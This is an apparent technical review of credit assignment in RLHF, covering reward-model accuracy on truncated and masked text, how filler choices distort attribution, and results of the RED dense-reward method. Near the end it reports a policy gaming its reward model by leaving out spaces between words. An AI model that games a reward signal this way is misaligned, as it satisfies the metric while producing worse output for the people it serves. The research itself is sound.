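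Methods that multiply each token's advantage by a weight for its apparent importance lack even the guarantee about totals. Suppose responses that begin with A score 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0, and responses with the alternative opening always score 0. Neither opening has an advantage. If the method gives A a weight of 2 in the good responses and 1 in the bad ones, A's average weighted advantage becomes 0.25 × 2 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and the policy learns to prefer A. The weights are all positive, so no single advantage changes sign, but the average changes because the weights depend on the response's score.

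### The best policy, the speed of training and where a run stops

The invariance theorems make a guarantee about the optimal policy, but RLHF runs stop after a limited number of updates, usually far from the optimum. The policy developers get depends on how fast it improves and where it is when they stop, and the theorems cover neither.

Research on simulated robots gives some idea of the trade-off. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that small values of λ, which give more bias and less noise, led to fast early progress, while large values gave better final performance. Schulman and colleagues got their best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99, but warn that bias can make an algorithm settle on a poor solution even with unlimited samples. A short run may therefore benefit from dense rewards that would hold back a longer one. Even the gain in speed isn't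 assured, since *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up training only marginally on a humanoid robot.

These experiments do not involve reward models or text, where errors may behave differently. Li and colleagues tested how well their method tolerates inaccurate credit by adding random noise to the token rewards, but random noise averages out over many responses. A reward model makes the same error every time the policy writes the same prefix. Until the value model has learned that error, each update pushes the policy in the same wrong direction. Recovery can then be slow, because a policy that has almost stopped writing a good token produces few samples that show the token is good.

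## Measured accuracy of reward models on prefixes and masked prompts

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on prefixes from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people picked the better of two assistant replies to the same conversation. They cut both replies after the same number of tokens and checked whether a reward model scored the opening of the preferred reply higher. Ordinary full-text reward models did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. These results are close to the 48% to 60% that Nikulkov found for half-length responses.

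The reward models in the study ranged from DeBERTa-v3-large, with under 1 billion parameters, to UltraRM, with 13 billion. Three others, built on Gemma and Llama models, had 2 to 7 billion.

### Agreement with other judges of the same prefixes

Xie and colleagues also asked two strong language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which of the cut replies was better. The reward models agreed with their judgments more than 65% of the time at every prefix length. Xie and colleagues conclude that reward models can judge the content of partial text, but that their scores for it don't reliably match the order of the full responses.

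The two tests measure different things. GPT-4 was instructed to pick the partial answer that better answers the user's question, not the one that would turn out better once finished. Suppose one reply to the egg question opens with "Boil the egg for seven minutes" and another with "Eggs are a good source of protein". A judge will pick the first, and a reward model may well agree, but the second reply could still end up with better instructions. For a method that uses each prefix score to predict the final score, the relevant accuracy is the 57% to 60% figure.

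Agreement of 65% is also modest, since two judges choosing at random would agree half the time. The judges were language models used in place of people, so they may share a reward model's preferences, such as one for confident openings. In a small test by Rashid and colleagues, two human judges agreed on truncated summaries only about half the time.

### Why 100% is out of reach

Two short prefixes may not yet differ in quality, and even a perfect reward model can't determine from a prefix how the response will continue. In the earlier example, sentence A leads to a score of 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, while the alternative always leads to 0. The alternative is preferred in 56% of comparisons, so the best possible prefix score always ranks it higher and has an accuracy of 56%.

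In general, the ceiling is the average of

max(p, 1 − p)

over all pairs of prefixes, where p is the probability that the response with the first prefix beats the response with the second. For very short prefixes, p will often be close to one half. An accuracy of 57% at 5 tokens could therefore be near the ceiling or well below it, and Xie and colleagues do not estimate where the ceiling lies.

Accuracy on complete replies gives a rough upper limit for accuracy on prefixes. A reward model that Dou and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF matched the human choice for 72.0% of complete pairs. If the models in the prefix test would do about as well on complete replies, the first 50 tokens gave them 10 of the 22 percentage points they could gain over guessing. Even the reward models that Xie and colleagues retrained on prefixes from this kind of data reached only about 65% at 50 tokens.

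GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 matched the human label less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% of the time at 50. Accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the judges could declare a tie when the two texts were the same, and a tie counted as a miss. Ties also lower the measured accuracy of reward models. If both replies open with the same five words, their prefixes get the same score, which counts as a failure because the preferred reply must score strictly higher.

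Score consistency, the property that Xie and colleagues want to measure, has a related difficulty. They define it to require that whenever one response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. In the example, A scores 3 with its good ending and the rival scores 0, so opening A must score at least as high as the rival opening. With its bad ending, A scores −1, so the rival opening must score at least as high as A. Both conditions hold only if the two openings get the same score, and the measure would count that tie as a failure.

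Xie and colleagues prove that a consistent reward model leads a greedy search to the highest-scoring response, but the proof does not account for ties. A reward model that gives every prefix the same score satisfies the definition of consistency, yet its scores provide no basis for choosing the right candidate.

The test also uses human labels instead of the reward model's own ranking of the complete replies. A model that wrongly prefers both the worse reply and its opening is consistent by the definition but counts as inconsistent in the test. The measured 57% and 60% therefore reflect both errors on prefixes and errors the model would make on complete text.

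### Large gaps between scores that predict little

Xie and colleagues also measured the absolute gap between the two prefix scores, and they interpret a larger gap as greater confidence. The gap grew with prefix length. UltraRM reached 63% of its largest gap by 15 tokens, while DeBERTa reached about the same percentage by 35 tokens.

But the gaps approach two-thirds of their full size while the ranking is still right only about 60% of the time. Some of these early gaps may reflect real differences that the rest of the reply reverses. Still, a training algorithm uses the size of a reward as well as its sign, so a reward model that produces large gaps too early gives the policy large rewards that have little to do with the final score.

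Ranking accuracy also misses much of what dense rewards depend on. The test compares two different replies cut at the same length, but a dense reward usually compares a prefix with a slightly longer prefix of the same reply. The test therefore cannot detect the arbitrary constants that preference training on equal-length prefixes leaves in the credit. The replies also came from a fixed dataset. Replies that one policy writes to the same prompt may be more alike, which would make their prefixes harder to rank.

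### Prompts with the beginning removed

Reward models seem to stay much more accurate when the prompt is masked, which leaves both responses whole, than when the responses are truncated. Dou and colleagues ran their deletion test, which removes text from the start of the prompt, on a reward model trained from Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt here includes the earlier turns of the conversation as well as the user's latest message.

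| Share of prompt removed | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.88% |
| 90% | 68.48% |
| 97% | 61.84% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model has learned a shortcut and bases its scores mainly on the response. With 97% of the prompt removed, it keeps more than half of its accuracy above chance (11.8 of 22 percentage points). Relying on the response isn't necessarily a fault, since people can also often tell which of two replies is better without seeing the question, for example when only one is polite and coherent.

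Another plausible explanation for the results at 50% and 90% is that the reward model relies on the latest message and ignores the rest, since the deletion starts with the oldest turns and reaches that message last. Dou and colleagues found that the parts of a prompt that matter for judging the response occur throughout it, but most often near its end. In a conversation of 200 tokens, removing 90% leaves 20 tokens, enough for a short question, while removing 97% leaves 6. The losses fit this explanation. Removing the first 50% of the prompt lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, removing the next 40% lowers it by another 3.4, and removing the next 7% lowers it by another 6.6. Removing only the latest message would help to separate the two explanations.

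Dou and colleagues also cite attention weights, which describe how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. Two special tokens, one at the start of the prompt and one at its end, received 60% to 89% of the attention, depending on the layer. The prompt's own text received little, but in six of the seven groups of layers it received at least as much as the response. The special token at the end of the prompt can carry information about the text before it, so some of the attention to that token may be indirect attention to the prompt.

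Other results from the same study are better evidence of neglect. In a few case studies, Dou and colleagues edited the prompt so that a good response no longer suited it, and the response still scored fairly high. They also trained a reward model to attend more to the relevant parts of the prompt. Its average accuracy on four test sets from other sources rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. In RLHF on summarisation, the policy trained with it won 62% and lost 29% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model. For helpful dialogue the figures were 38% and 22%, with many more ties. The larger benefit on summaries makes sense if standard reward models neglect the prompt, because judging a summary's accuracy requires the original text.

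Stable accuracy on masked prompts doesn't show that the scores are valid. Accuracy can stay the same because the removed text was irrelevant, because the question can be inferred from the response, or because the reward model never used the prompt. In the last case, measuring the prompt's influence by masking it would give a value near zero, even when the question completely determines which response is better.

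Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes that affect both responses equally. If masking lowers both scores by 2 points, the ranking stays the same. But a method that compares one response's score with and without the full prompt would attribute those 2 points to the missing words, even if the scores fell only because the masked prompt begins in the middle of a sentence.

### The part of a score that does not depend on the prompt

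Mao and colleagues tested for the same weakness with their swapped prompts. For QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on standard benchmarks, the score gaps between responses stayed centred on their original values in both datasets.

This is stronger evidence of neglect than the deletion test because the replacement also removes the latest message, and the result covers the size of the gap as well as its direction. Neither response answers the unrelated prompt, so a careful judge would have little reason to keep the original gap. However, QRM was trained on both datasets, so it may have partly memorised which responses won, and the effect could be weaker on new responses.

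Mao and colleagues then split a score into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which is the rest. Because preference training uses score gaps, they define the split for gaps. The prompt-free gap between two responses is the number d for which

average over prompts x of σ( gap under x − d ) = 1/2

Once d is subtracted, the reward model favours neither response on average across prompts. The left-hand side falls steadily as d rises, so a simple search finds d without training another model.

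Suppose one response recommends boiling an egg for seven minutes and another recommends twelve. When the user wants a soft yolk, the reward model scores the first response 3 points higher. When the user wants a hard yolk, it scores the second 1 point higher. If the two questions are equally likely, d is 1, because σ(2) and σ(−2) average to one half. The reward model therefore has a prompt-free preference of 1 point for the seven-minute answer, and a prompt-related preference of 2 points for whichever answer suits the question.

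The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to produce both responses, which keeps irrelevant prompts from dominating. However, if two long responses could only have come from one prompt in the dataset, that prompt gets nearly all the weight, and the whole reward gap counts as "prompt-free" even if the reward model relied heavily on the prompt. Mao and colleagues accept this and describe the prompt-free part as a joint product of the reward model and the data.

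Separating out the prompt-free part of the score helps explain how a masked prompt can produce a score that looks normal. Masking the prompt doesn't change that part, so the score may mostly reflect a general preference for certain kinds of responses.

### Small edits to complete responses

Removing a sentence from a response changes both the response's meaning and its form. Credit assignment should measure only how the change in meaning affects the reward model's score. Tests that alter a response's form but keep its meaning therefore give an idea of how much form alone can affect the score.

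*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of edit to pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The edits, which include putting spaces around punctuation, adding typos, paraphrasing, and wrapping the text in quotation marks, should not change which response is better. The paper tests ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters that were among the best on RewardBench at the end of 2024.

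Reward models of all types and sizes lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%. In the maths problems, the correct solution always had its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case, because the reward models had partly learned to recognise the box. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same benchmark to compare training methods for reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

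Some edits barely affected accuracy but still changed the scores a lot. This matters more for credit assignment than for ranking. If adding spaces around punctuation can change a response's score, so can the blank spaces left by a removed sentence, and a method that subtracts the score without the sentence from the score with it will attribute the whole change to that sentence.

Wu and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on edited text by training a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. The average loss fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points on chat pairs and from 20.7 to 15.8 points on reasoning pairs, although nearly all the edits were of kinds the model had not seen in training. Accuracy on the unedited chat pairs dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%. The method requires knowing the right score for the altered text, which for a paraphrase is the original's score. Removing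 a sentence usually changes the right score, and there is no agreed way to determine the new one.

Razin and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy averaged 75.2% on new responses, but fell to 66.5% when they paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The typical gap between two scores only fell from 1.01 to 0.98 standard deviations, so, as with short prefixes, the gaps stayed large when the rankings became less reliable.

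They also tested implicit reward models, which have no separate output for the score. An implicit reward model is a language model whose score for a response is

β · log( π(response) / π_ref(response) )

where π is the trained model and π_ref is usually the same model before training. This score is a sum of one term per token, so it supplies a score for every prefix automatically, which makes it a tempting source of dense rewards. But Razin and colleagues show that implicit reward models rely more on the exact tokens in a response. Their accuracy was 64.6% on new responses and 60.2% on paraphrased or translated ones. In a simpler test, the models learned to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree. Both types ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still always right, while the implicit ones were right only about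 2% of the time.

The advantage doesn't hold for every kind of unfamiliar text. When Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on maths and code, the implicit reward models were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the ordinary ones. Robustness to paraphrase is therefore weak evidence of robustness to other changes, including missing text.

None of these studies measures accuracy on responses with a sentence or longer span missing from the middle. The closest test is an edit in *reWordBench* that deletes one random word from the prompt and one from each response. Wu and colleagues kept a deletion only if a separate model classified the text as still similar in meaning, and otherwise tried another word. A subset query often removes a part because its absence might change the meaning, so even perfect accuracy after one-word deletions would not show that a reward model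 can score the text left by such a query.

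## How the choice of filler changes the score

To measure what a sentence contributes, a method has to compare the full response with another text, which the filler determines. The sentence's credit therefore depends on both the sentence and the filler.

Take sentence C of the egg answer, "That stops the yolk from cooking any further." The full answer scores 3. Suppose the reward model gives these invented scores to three versions without C:

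| What replaces C | Score | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Blank spaces | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| "I hope this helps." | 3.2 | −0.2 |

The three credits measure different things. The first compares the answer with a shorter one that lacks the explanation. The second compares it with an answer that ends in a long blank, which looks like a formatting fault. The third compares the explanation with a polite closing line, which this reward model scores slightly higher. Depending on the filler, the policy gets a small reward, a large reward or a penalty for explaining the cold water.

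For training, the most useful comparison is with text the policy might have written. After sentence B, the policy could stop or add a polite closing line, but it would almost never write forty spaces. Most of the 2.0 credit therefore rewards the policy for avoiding a mistake it was very unlikely to make.

### What each filler changes besides the content

**Deletion** removes the text and joins what is left. The result contains only ordinary tokens, but it is shorter, and later tokens move to earlier positions. Removing a phrase can break the grammar, and removing a sentence can change what a word refers to, as when "that" in the egg answer came to mean the boiling. Nothing marks the gap, so the reward model scores the result as a finished answer. If the model favours long answers, every sentence also gets some credit for its length.

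An **attention mask** leaves tokens in the text but stops the network from drawing on them when it processes other tokens. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, note that, unlike deletion, this keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions. The reward model therefore processes a response with a jump in its position numbers. Developers routinely use attention masks to hide padding, but padding normally sits at one end of a text, so training rarely includes such a jump.

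A **mask token** is a special token that replaces a hidden word. It preserves the text's length and positions and marks the gap. BERT and similar language models learn during pretraining to predict the words behind mask tokens, so they have practice treating one as missing information. Most current reward models start from language models that learned to predict the next token instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction between next-token models and its own model, which learned to fill in masked tokens at every position. Next-token models have no equivalent training, and they never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information.

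A **zero embedding** replaces the vector that represents a token inside the network with zeros. Length and positions stay the same, but no real token has this vector. Other tokens can still attend to that position, so zeroing the vector is not the same as removing the token. Using the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary instead is just as artificial.

**Blank spaces**, which Cao and colleagues use, are ordinary characters, but a long run of them is unusual. They may not preserve the text's length in tokens, because many tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) merge such a run into a few tokens.

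**Repeated padding** preserves the length but puts the padding token where the model has rarely had to process it. Developers use padding to make the texts in a batch equally long, and normally hide it with an attention mask. Padding used as filler is unmasked and sits in the middle of the text, often many times in a row. Some Qwen models also use the padding token to mark the end of a text, so they could treat a row of padding as the end of the response.

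The end-of-sequence marker is an even riskier filler. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids it because it can act as an attention sink, a token that draws a lot of attention regardless of the content. But *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes established methods that replace whole sentences with such markers.

The last option is to **average over plausible replacements**. A language model writes several passages that could fill the gap, and the method averages the scores of the resulting texts. Every version is ordinary text if the language model is good enough. But each passage adds content of its own, so the credit depends on which model writes the passages. The method is also slow. Hase and colleagues found it more than ten times slower than the other fillers they tried, even with only ten samples per text.

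### Five fillers compared on text classifiers

Hase and colleagues compared five of these fillers: deletion, attention masks, mask tokens, zero embeddings and plausible replacements. They trained classifiers from two transformer language models, BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, on two datasets, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. On SNLI, the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and on SST-2, it predicts whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The researchers then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the classifiers' accuracy.

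Every filler removes the same amount of the original text, so if one lowers accuracy more than another, Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to how unlike the classifier's training data the altered text is.

Attention masks and mask tokens worked best. The table shows the better one's largest lead over the third-best filler, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Classifier | SNLI | SST-2 |
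|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 | 4.72 |

For BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points less accurate than mask tokens. Plausible replacements often trailed the best filler by more than 10 points. Hase and colleagues recommend attention masks or mask tokens for models not trained on altered text. Training the classifiers on such text almost eliminated the differences between fillers.

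For RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points less accurate than attention masking. Both methods hide the tokens completely and differ only in the position numbers of the remaining tokens, so these seem to account for the difference in accuracy. The result is surprising because deletion produces the more normal-looking input. One possible reason is that deletion numbers the remaining tokens consecutively, which makes unrelated words look like neighbours, while attention masking leaves a jump in the position numbers that keeps them apart.

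The poor result for plausible replacements is less convincing. For the other four fillers, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction. Generating plausible replacements was so slow that the researchers used only one set. Ten versions together retain far more of the original text than one does, so the vote probably accounts for part of the gap in results.

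Accuracy is also an unfair measure for this filler. Suppose a reviewer calls a film "dull and lifeless", the test removes those words, and the language model replaces them with "warm and funny". The new sentence is ordinary and the classifier correctly calls it positive, but the test counts an error because the original label was negative. Accuracy falls here because the filler adds content, not because the text is unfamiliar.

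### Lost information and unfamiliar input

A score may drop after a removal because the model has lost useful information or because the input is now unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs, and then replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.

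| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 76.68% |
| Complete | 90% replaced | 0.5% |
| 90% replaced | 90% replaced | 63.53% |

Without retraining, the classifier lost about 76 points of accuracy. A classifier retrained on altered images lost only about 13, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar input. The 13 points may understate how much information the original classifier lost, because the retrained one could learn to use the remaining pixels better. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned during training to treat it as uninformative.

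Their remedy is to retrain a model on altered data to find out which inputs matter. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) cautions that relying on this procedure alone can also mislead, because its results partly reflect the structure of the data.

Hase and colleagues think the objection is too weak. They argue that when a single trained model's prediction changes, the cause is clearly the replacement of part of the input, and that a model trained on similar altered input would be a different model. They object instead that an explanation should reflect what a model learned from its data, while its output on unfamiliar input depends heavily on the random starting weights and on design choices.

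One example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's importance is the change in the model's output when a mask token replaces the word. Every word is therefore compared with the same output, the one the model gives for a lone mask token. No training example contained a lone mask token, so every word's importance depends on an output that the training data did not determine.

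Both arguments apply to credit assignment. A reward is meant to make the policy more or less likely to write a sentence again, so it matters whether the blanks lowered the score because an explanation was missing or because they looked odd. If the deletion score of 2.6 in the egg example is right, 1.6 of the 2.0 points of credit come from the blanks themselves.

The argument about random weights implies that a sentence's credit can depend on the training seed. Suppose two reward models that differ only in their seed both give the full egg answer a 3.0, but with sentence B blanked out, one scores it 1.0 and the other 2.4. The first would give B a credit of 2.0 and the second 0.6.

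### From classifiers to reward models

The general problem carries over to reward models, because it arises whenever a network processes text that its training did not cover. The ranking of fillers may not carry over, because mask tokens did well with BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained with them, and a reward model based on Llama or Qwen was not. Attention masks are a better candidate because they need no special token, but they still leave a jump in position numbers where text is hidden.

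The two kinds of model also have different tasks. A sentiment classifier can ignore a gap and use the remaining words, but a reward model scores quality, and a gap in an answer is normally a defect. The reward model cannot distinguish a blank that stands for hidden text from one that is part of a badly written response. A low score could therefore be accurate for the blanked text but useless for credit assignment.

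As in the tests with edited responses, accuracy does not reflect some errors that matter for rewards. A classifier's accuracy changes only when its top answer changes, but a filler that lowers a reward model's score by half a point raises the credit by half a point.

Newer experiments use models closer to today's reward models. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions. They replaced words with a placeholder, dropped tokens or used attention masks, and measured how much the overall frequencies of the model's answers shifted. Across these tests and others on image classifiers and models for tabular data, the distortion depended strongly on the share of the input removed, and replacing the standard filler with another gave inconsistent results. Built-in support for missing values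 made the distortion worse on two of the tabular datasets.

Sridhar and colleagues reduced the distortion by applying a linear correction to the model's outputs, ideally a separate one for each share of the input removed. For a reward model, which outputs one number, this would mean multiplying the score by one constant and adding another. This could remove a penalty common to all responses with half their text missing, but with a positive multiplier it could not change the order of two such responses. The correction would also need a different target, because Sridhar and colleagues fit theirs so that altered inputs give the same prediction as the originals, while a response that has lost a useful sentence should score lower than the original.

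Researchers usually can't compare the effect of a filler with the effect of leaving the input out entirely. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) could do this in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* because they studied Qwen3-VL-4B, a language model that accepts images but can also run without one. They replaced the image in 100 yes/no questions with each filler, then compared the model's answers with those it gave when it received no image. A perfect filler would have a KL divergence of 0 from the no-image answers.

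| What replaces the image | KL divergence from no image |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | 0.37 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 |
| Padding embedding | 1.45 |
| Black image | 2.72 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 |
| Grey image | 3.27 |

The attention mask came by far the closest to true absence but did not match it. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also used the fillers to compute how much each answer relied on the text instead of the image. All six ranked the questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 with the attention mask. But the average value ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the filler. Different fillers can therefore produce similar rankings but different values, and a policy in training receives the values. The correlations also compare whole questions, so they don't show that different fillers give individual tokens similar importance.

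Attribution methods estimate how much each input token influenced an output. Two studies of next-token language models tested whether the choice of filler changes which method looks best. In *Jacobian Scopes*, switching from zero embeddings to padding did not change the main conclusion on LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. The choice mattered more in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), where results were consistent across different generators of plausible replacement text but not across other ways of replacing tokens. Plausible text did better here than in the test by Hase and colleagues, which fits the suspicion that their test put this filler at a disadvantage.

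In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu and colleagues compared four fillers on their process reward model. For each filler, they trained a policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the resulting token rewards and measured its average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

| Filler behind the token rewards | Accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average embedding | 52.5% |
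| Zero embedding | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn marker | 50.3% |

Giving every token in a step the same reward, with no filler, led to 50.6%. Token-level credit scored 3.2 points higher than this when the filler was the padding token, and slightly lower when it was the end-of-turn marker. Wu and colleagues suggest that the marker is a poor filler because it is closely tied to the completion of a response, which the reward model scores. Padding almost never occurs inside a response, so it carries little meaning there.

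These results say little about how reward models react to fillers, because this reward model never processes one. The filler appears only in the gradient estimate, which uses the original text:

credit of token i ≈ (gradient at token i) · (embedding of token i − embedding of the filler)

The filler only sets the direction in which the method extrapolates. A different filler changes the credit even if the reward model would have scored both altered texts the same. Differences of about a point could also come from chance variation between training runs.

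### The fully blanked response as zero point

In each of the orders that a Shapley value averages over, the first part has nothing before it, so its contribution is its own score minus the score of a response with every part removed. That fully blanked response is the zero point, and the credits add up to

score of the full response − value of the zero point

Researchers can either get the score for a fully masked text from the reward model or set it themselves. Koo and colleagues fit a linear model to the reward model's scores and include a constant for such a text. Cao and colleagues define its score as 0, so their credits add up to the full score.

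A score of 0 has no special meaning, however, because preference training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Suppose the reward model would give the fully blanked egg answer a −3. If that score replaces 0 as the zero point, the credits for the three sentences add up to 6 instead of 3. Each sentence comes first in a third of the orders, so each gains one point, and a credit of −0.5 becomes 0.5. The sentences' ranking by credit stays the same, but the sign of a credit can depend on the zero point.

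If the filler preserves length, using the reward model's own score for the blanked text instead of a fixed 0 can let the policy gain credit by writing longer answers. For example, if the reward model gives −3 to 20 blanks and −5 to 200, the longer of two responses with the same full score receives 2 points more in total credit. The total then no longer matches the sparse reward. Using an empty response as the baseline avoids this problem because it is the same for every response to a prompt.

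Fixing the zero point does not remove the filler's effect on the other subsets. Suppose each removed token lowers the score by c, in addition to any loss of content. If a part has l tokens, adding it removes l fillers and raises the score by c · l. When the part comes first, though, the comparison is between the fixed 0 and a text that still has fillers everywhere else. Averaged over all orders, the part's credit changes by

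c · (l − average number of tokens per part)

For a response with one sentence of 40 tokens and another of 4, the average is 22. If c is 0.1, the long sentence gains 1.8 points and the short one loses 1.8, whatever they contain. Using the reward model's score for the blanked text instead would raise the credits by 4 and 0.4, so the difference between them would still be off by 3.6 points. If the filler lowered the score by the same amount for any number of removed tokens, the errors would cancel under a fixed 0. The results of Sridhar and colleagues suggest that the penalty more likely varies with the amount removed.

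The tokens left in place also affect the zero point. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues never remove the answer instructions or the conversation's structural markers, and they subtract each example's own blanked value, so differences between prompt templates do not affect the credits. For a reward model, the equivalent is to keep the prompt and the end-of-sequence marker. *Poolwise* showed that removing that marker alone can change scores considerably.

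Even with these precautions, a blank reply is such a bad answer that almost any sentence on the topic improves on it. Sampled completions, which Cao and colleagues name as the ideal, give a higher zero point. When every part is removed, the policy writes the whole response, so the zero point is the policy's average score on that prompt. The credits then add up to the response's score minus that average.

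## Training runs that score every prefix, and responses cut off by a length limit

Scoring prefixes avoids having to choose a filler. Li and colleagues tested their prefix-scoring method, RED (reward redistribution), on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### How RED computes its rewards

Once the policy has written a complete response, RED applies the reward model's final linear layer at every token instead of only the last, so each token t gets a score Sₜ for the text up to that point. The reward for token t is

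w · (Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁) + (1 − w) · (S_T if t is the last token, otherwise 0) − KL penalty

The weight w mixes the dense reward with the sparse one. Setting w to 0 gives standard RLHF, and at 1 the tokens receive only the changes in score. With LLaMA-7B on question answering, the average reward tended to rise as w increased from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues set w to 1 except in summarisation with the two newer base models, where they used 0.5. The rest of PPO stays the same, with λ at 0.95.

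Applying this formula with w at 1 to part of the example summary from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* gives these rewards:

| Token | Score so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| with | −5.85 | −1.38 |
| GF | −4.99 | +0.86 |
| for | −7.04 | −2.05 |
| … | | |
| me | −3.93 | +0.70 |
| alone | −1.83 | +2.10 |
| ? | 0.24 | +2.07 |
| end-of-sequence marker | 0.65 | +0.41 |

Adding the word "for" lowers the policy's score by 2.05 points, probably because a summary that stops there looks unfinished. Later tokens bring the score back up, and nothing suggests that "for" was a bad choice.

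Li and colleagues asked 20 people to check ten examples each of the rewards that RED produced, and the participants judged 97% of the examples reasonable. The researchers told them in the questionnaire to consider only the most important words, so a penalty on "for" would not have counted. The questionnaire included no random rewards for comparison.

### Reward gains and an outside judge

The question-answering runs used Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts with seven ranked responses each. The summarisation runs used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts. After training, Li and colleagues measured the average reward on test prompts and used GPT-4 to compare each trained policy's responses with the starting model's.

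| Task and base model | Reward at start | Reward, PPO | Reward, PPO with RED | GPT-4 wins and losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins and losses, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | −1.845 | 1.455 | 3.475 | 33.5%, 31.5% | 59.5%, 20.5% |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 2.513 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 38.0%, 25.5% | 44.5%, 31.5% |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | −1.014 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 28.5%, 22.0% | 33.5%, 28.5% |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.222 | 56.5%, 41.5% | 65.5%, 32.5% |
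| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 79.0%, 19.5% | 78.5%, 21.5% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | −3.022 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 61.5%, 30.5% | 67.0%, 23.0% |

RED raised the reward in all six settings, but results as judged by GPT-4 clearly improved in only three. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, RED more than doubled the reward gained in training, from 1.5 to 3.1 points. Wins minus losses, as judged by GPT-4, rose only from 12.5 to 13 points, because RED turned ties into losses about as often as into wins. With LLaMA on TL;DR, the reward barely changed, but wins rose by 9 points.

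Some of this is chance. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each test used 200 comparisons, so the standard error on wins minus losses would be about 6 points. RED's advantage is far larger than that only in the first row.

The two measures can also diverge because the policy exploits the reward model's errors. In an extreme case from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, two runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached higher rewards than the others, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to leave out the spaces between words.

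GPT-4 is also not a fully independent judge of the policies on Nectar, because the reward model learned from rankings that GPT-4 produced. The reward model's scores and GPT-4's evaluations should therefore agree more than they would if the judge were independent, but they still diverged for LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5.

Direct comparisons are more favourable to RED. When GPT-4 chose between responses from PPO with RED and plain PPO on Nectar, RED won 33.0% to 19.5% with LLaMA and 41.0% to 29.0% with LLaMA3. On TL;DR, it won 51.5% to 43.5% with LLaMA and 51.5% to 46.0% with LLaMA3. Twenty people also picked the best of three responses to each of ten questions per dataset. They chose RED's response 42.0% of the time on Nectar and 46.5% on TL;DR, compared with 23.5% and 36.5% for plain PPO. RED probably improves these policies, but by less than the rewards suggest.

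The results were more mixed with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. RED raised the share of safe responses in all four PPO settings. It was also tested with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an algorithm that replaces the value model with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. In a run with RLOO, RED raised the average helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270, but the harm score also rose, from 0.852 to 2.049, and the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

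### Why a dense reward can help when the best policy is the same

Since the sparse and dense rewards have the same best policy, a higher reward with RED means the sparse-reward run did not reach that policy.

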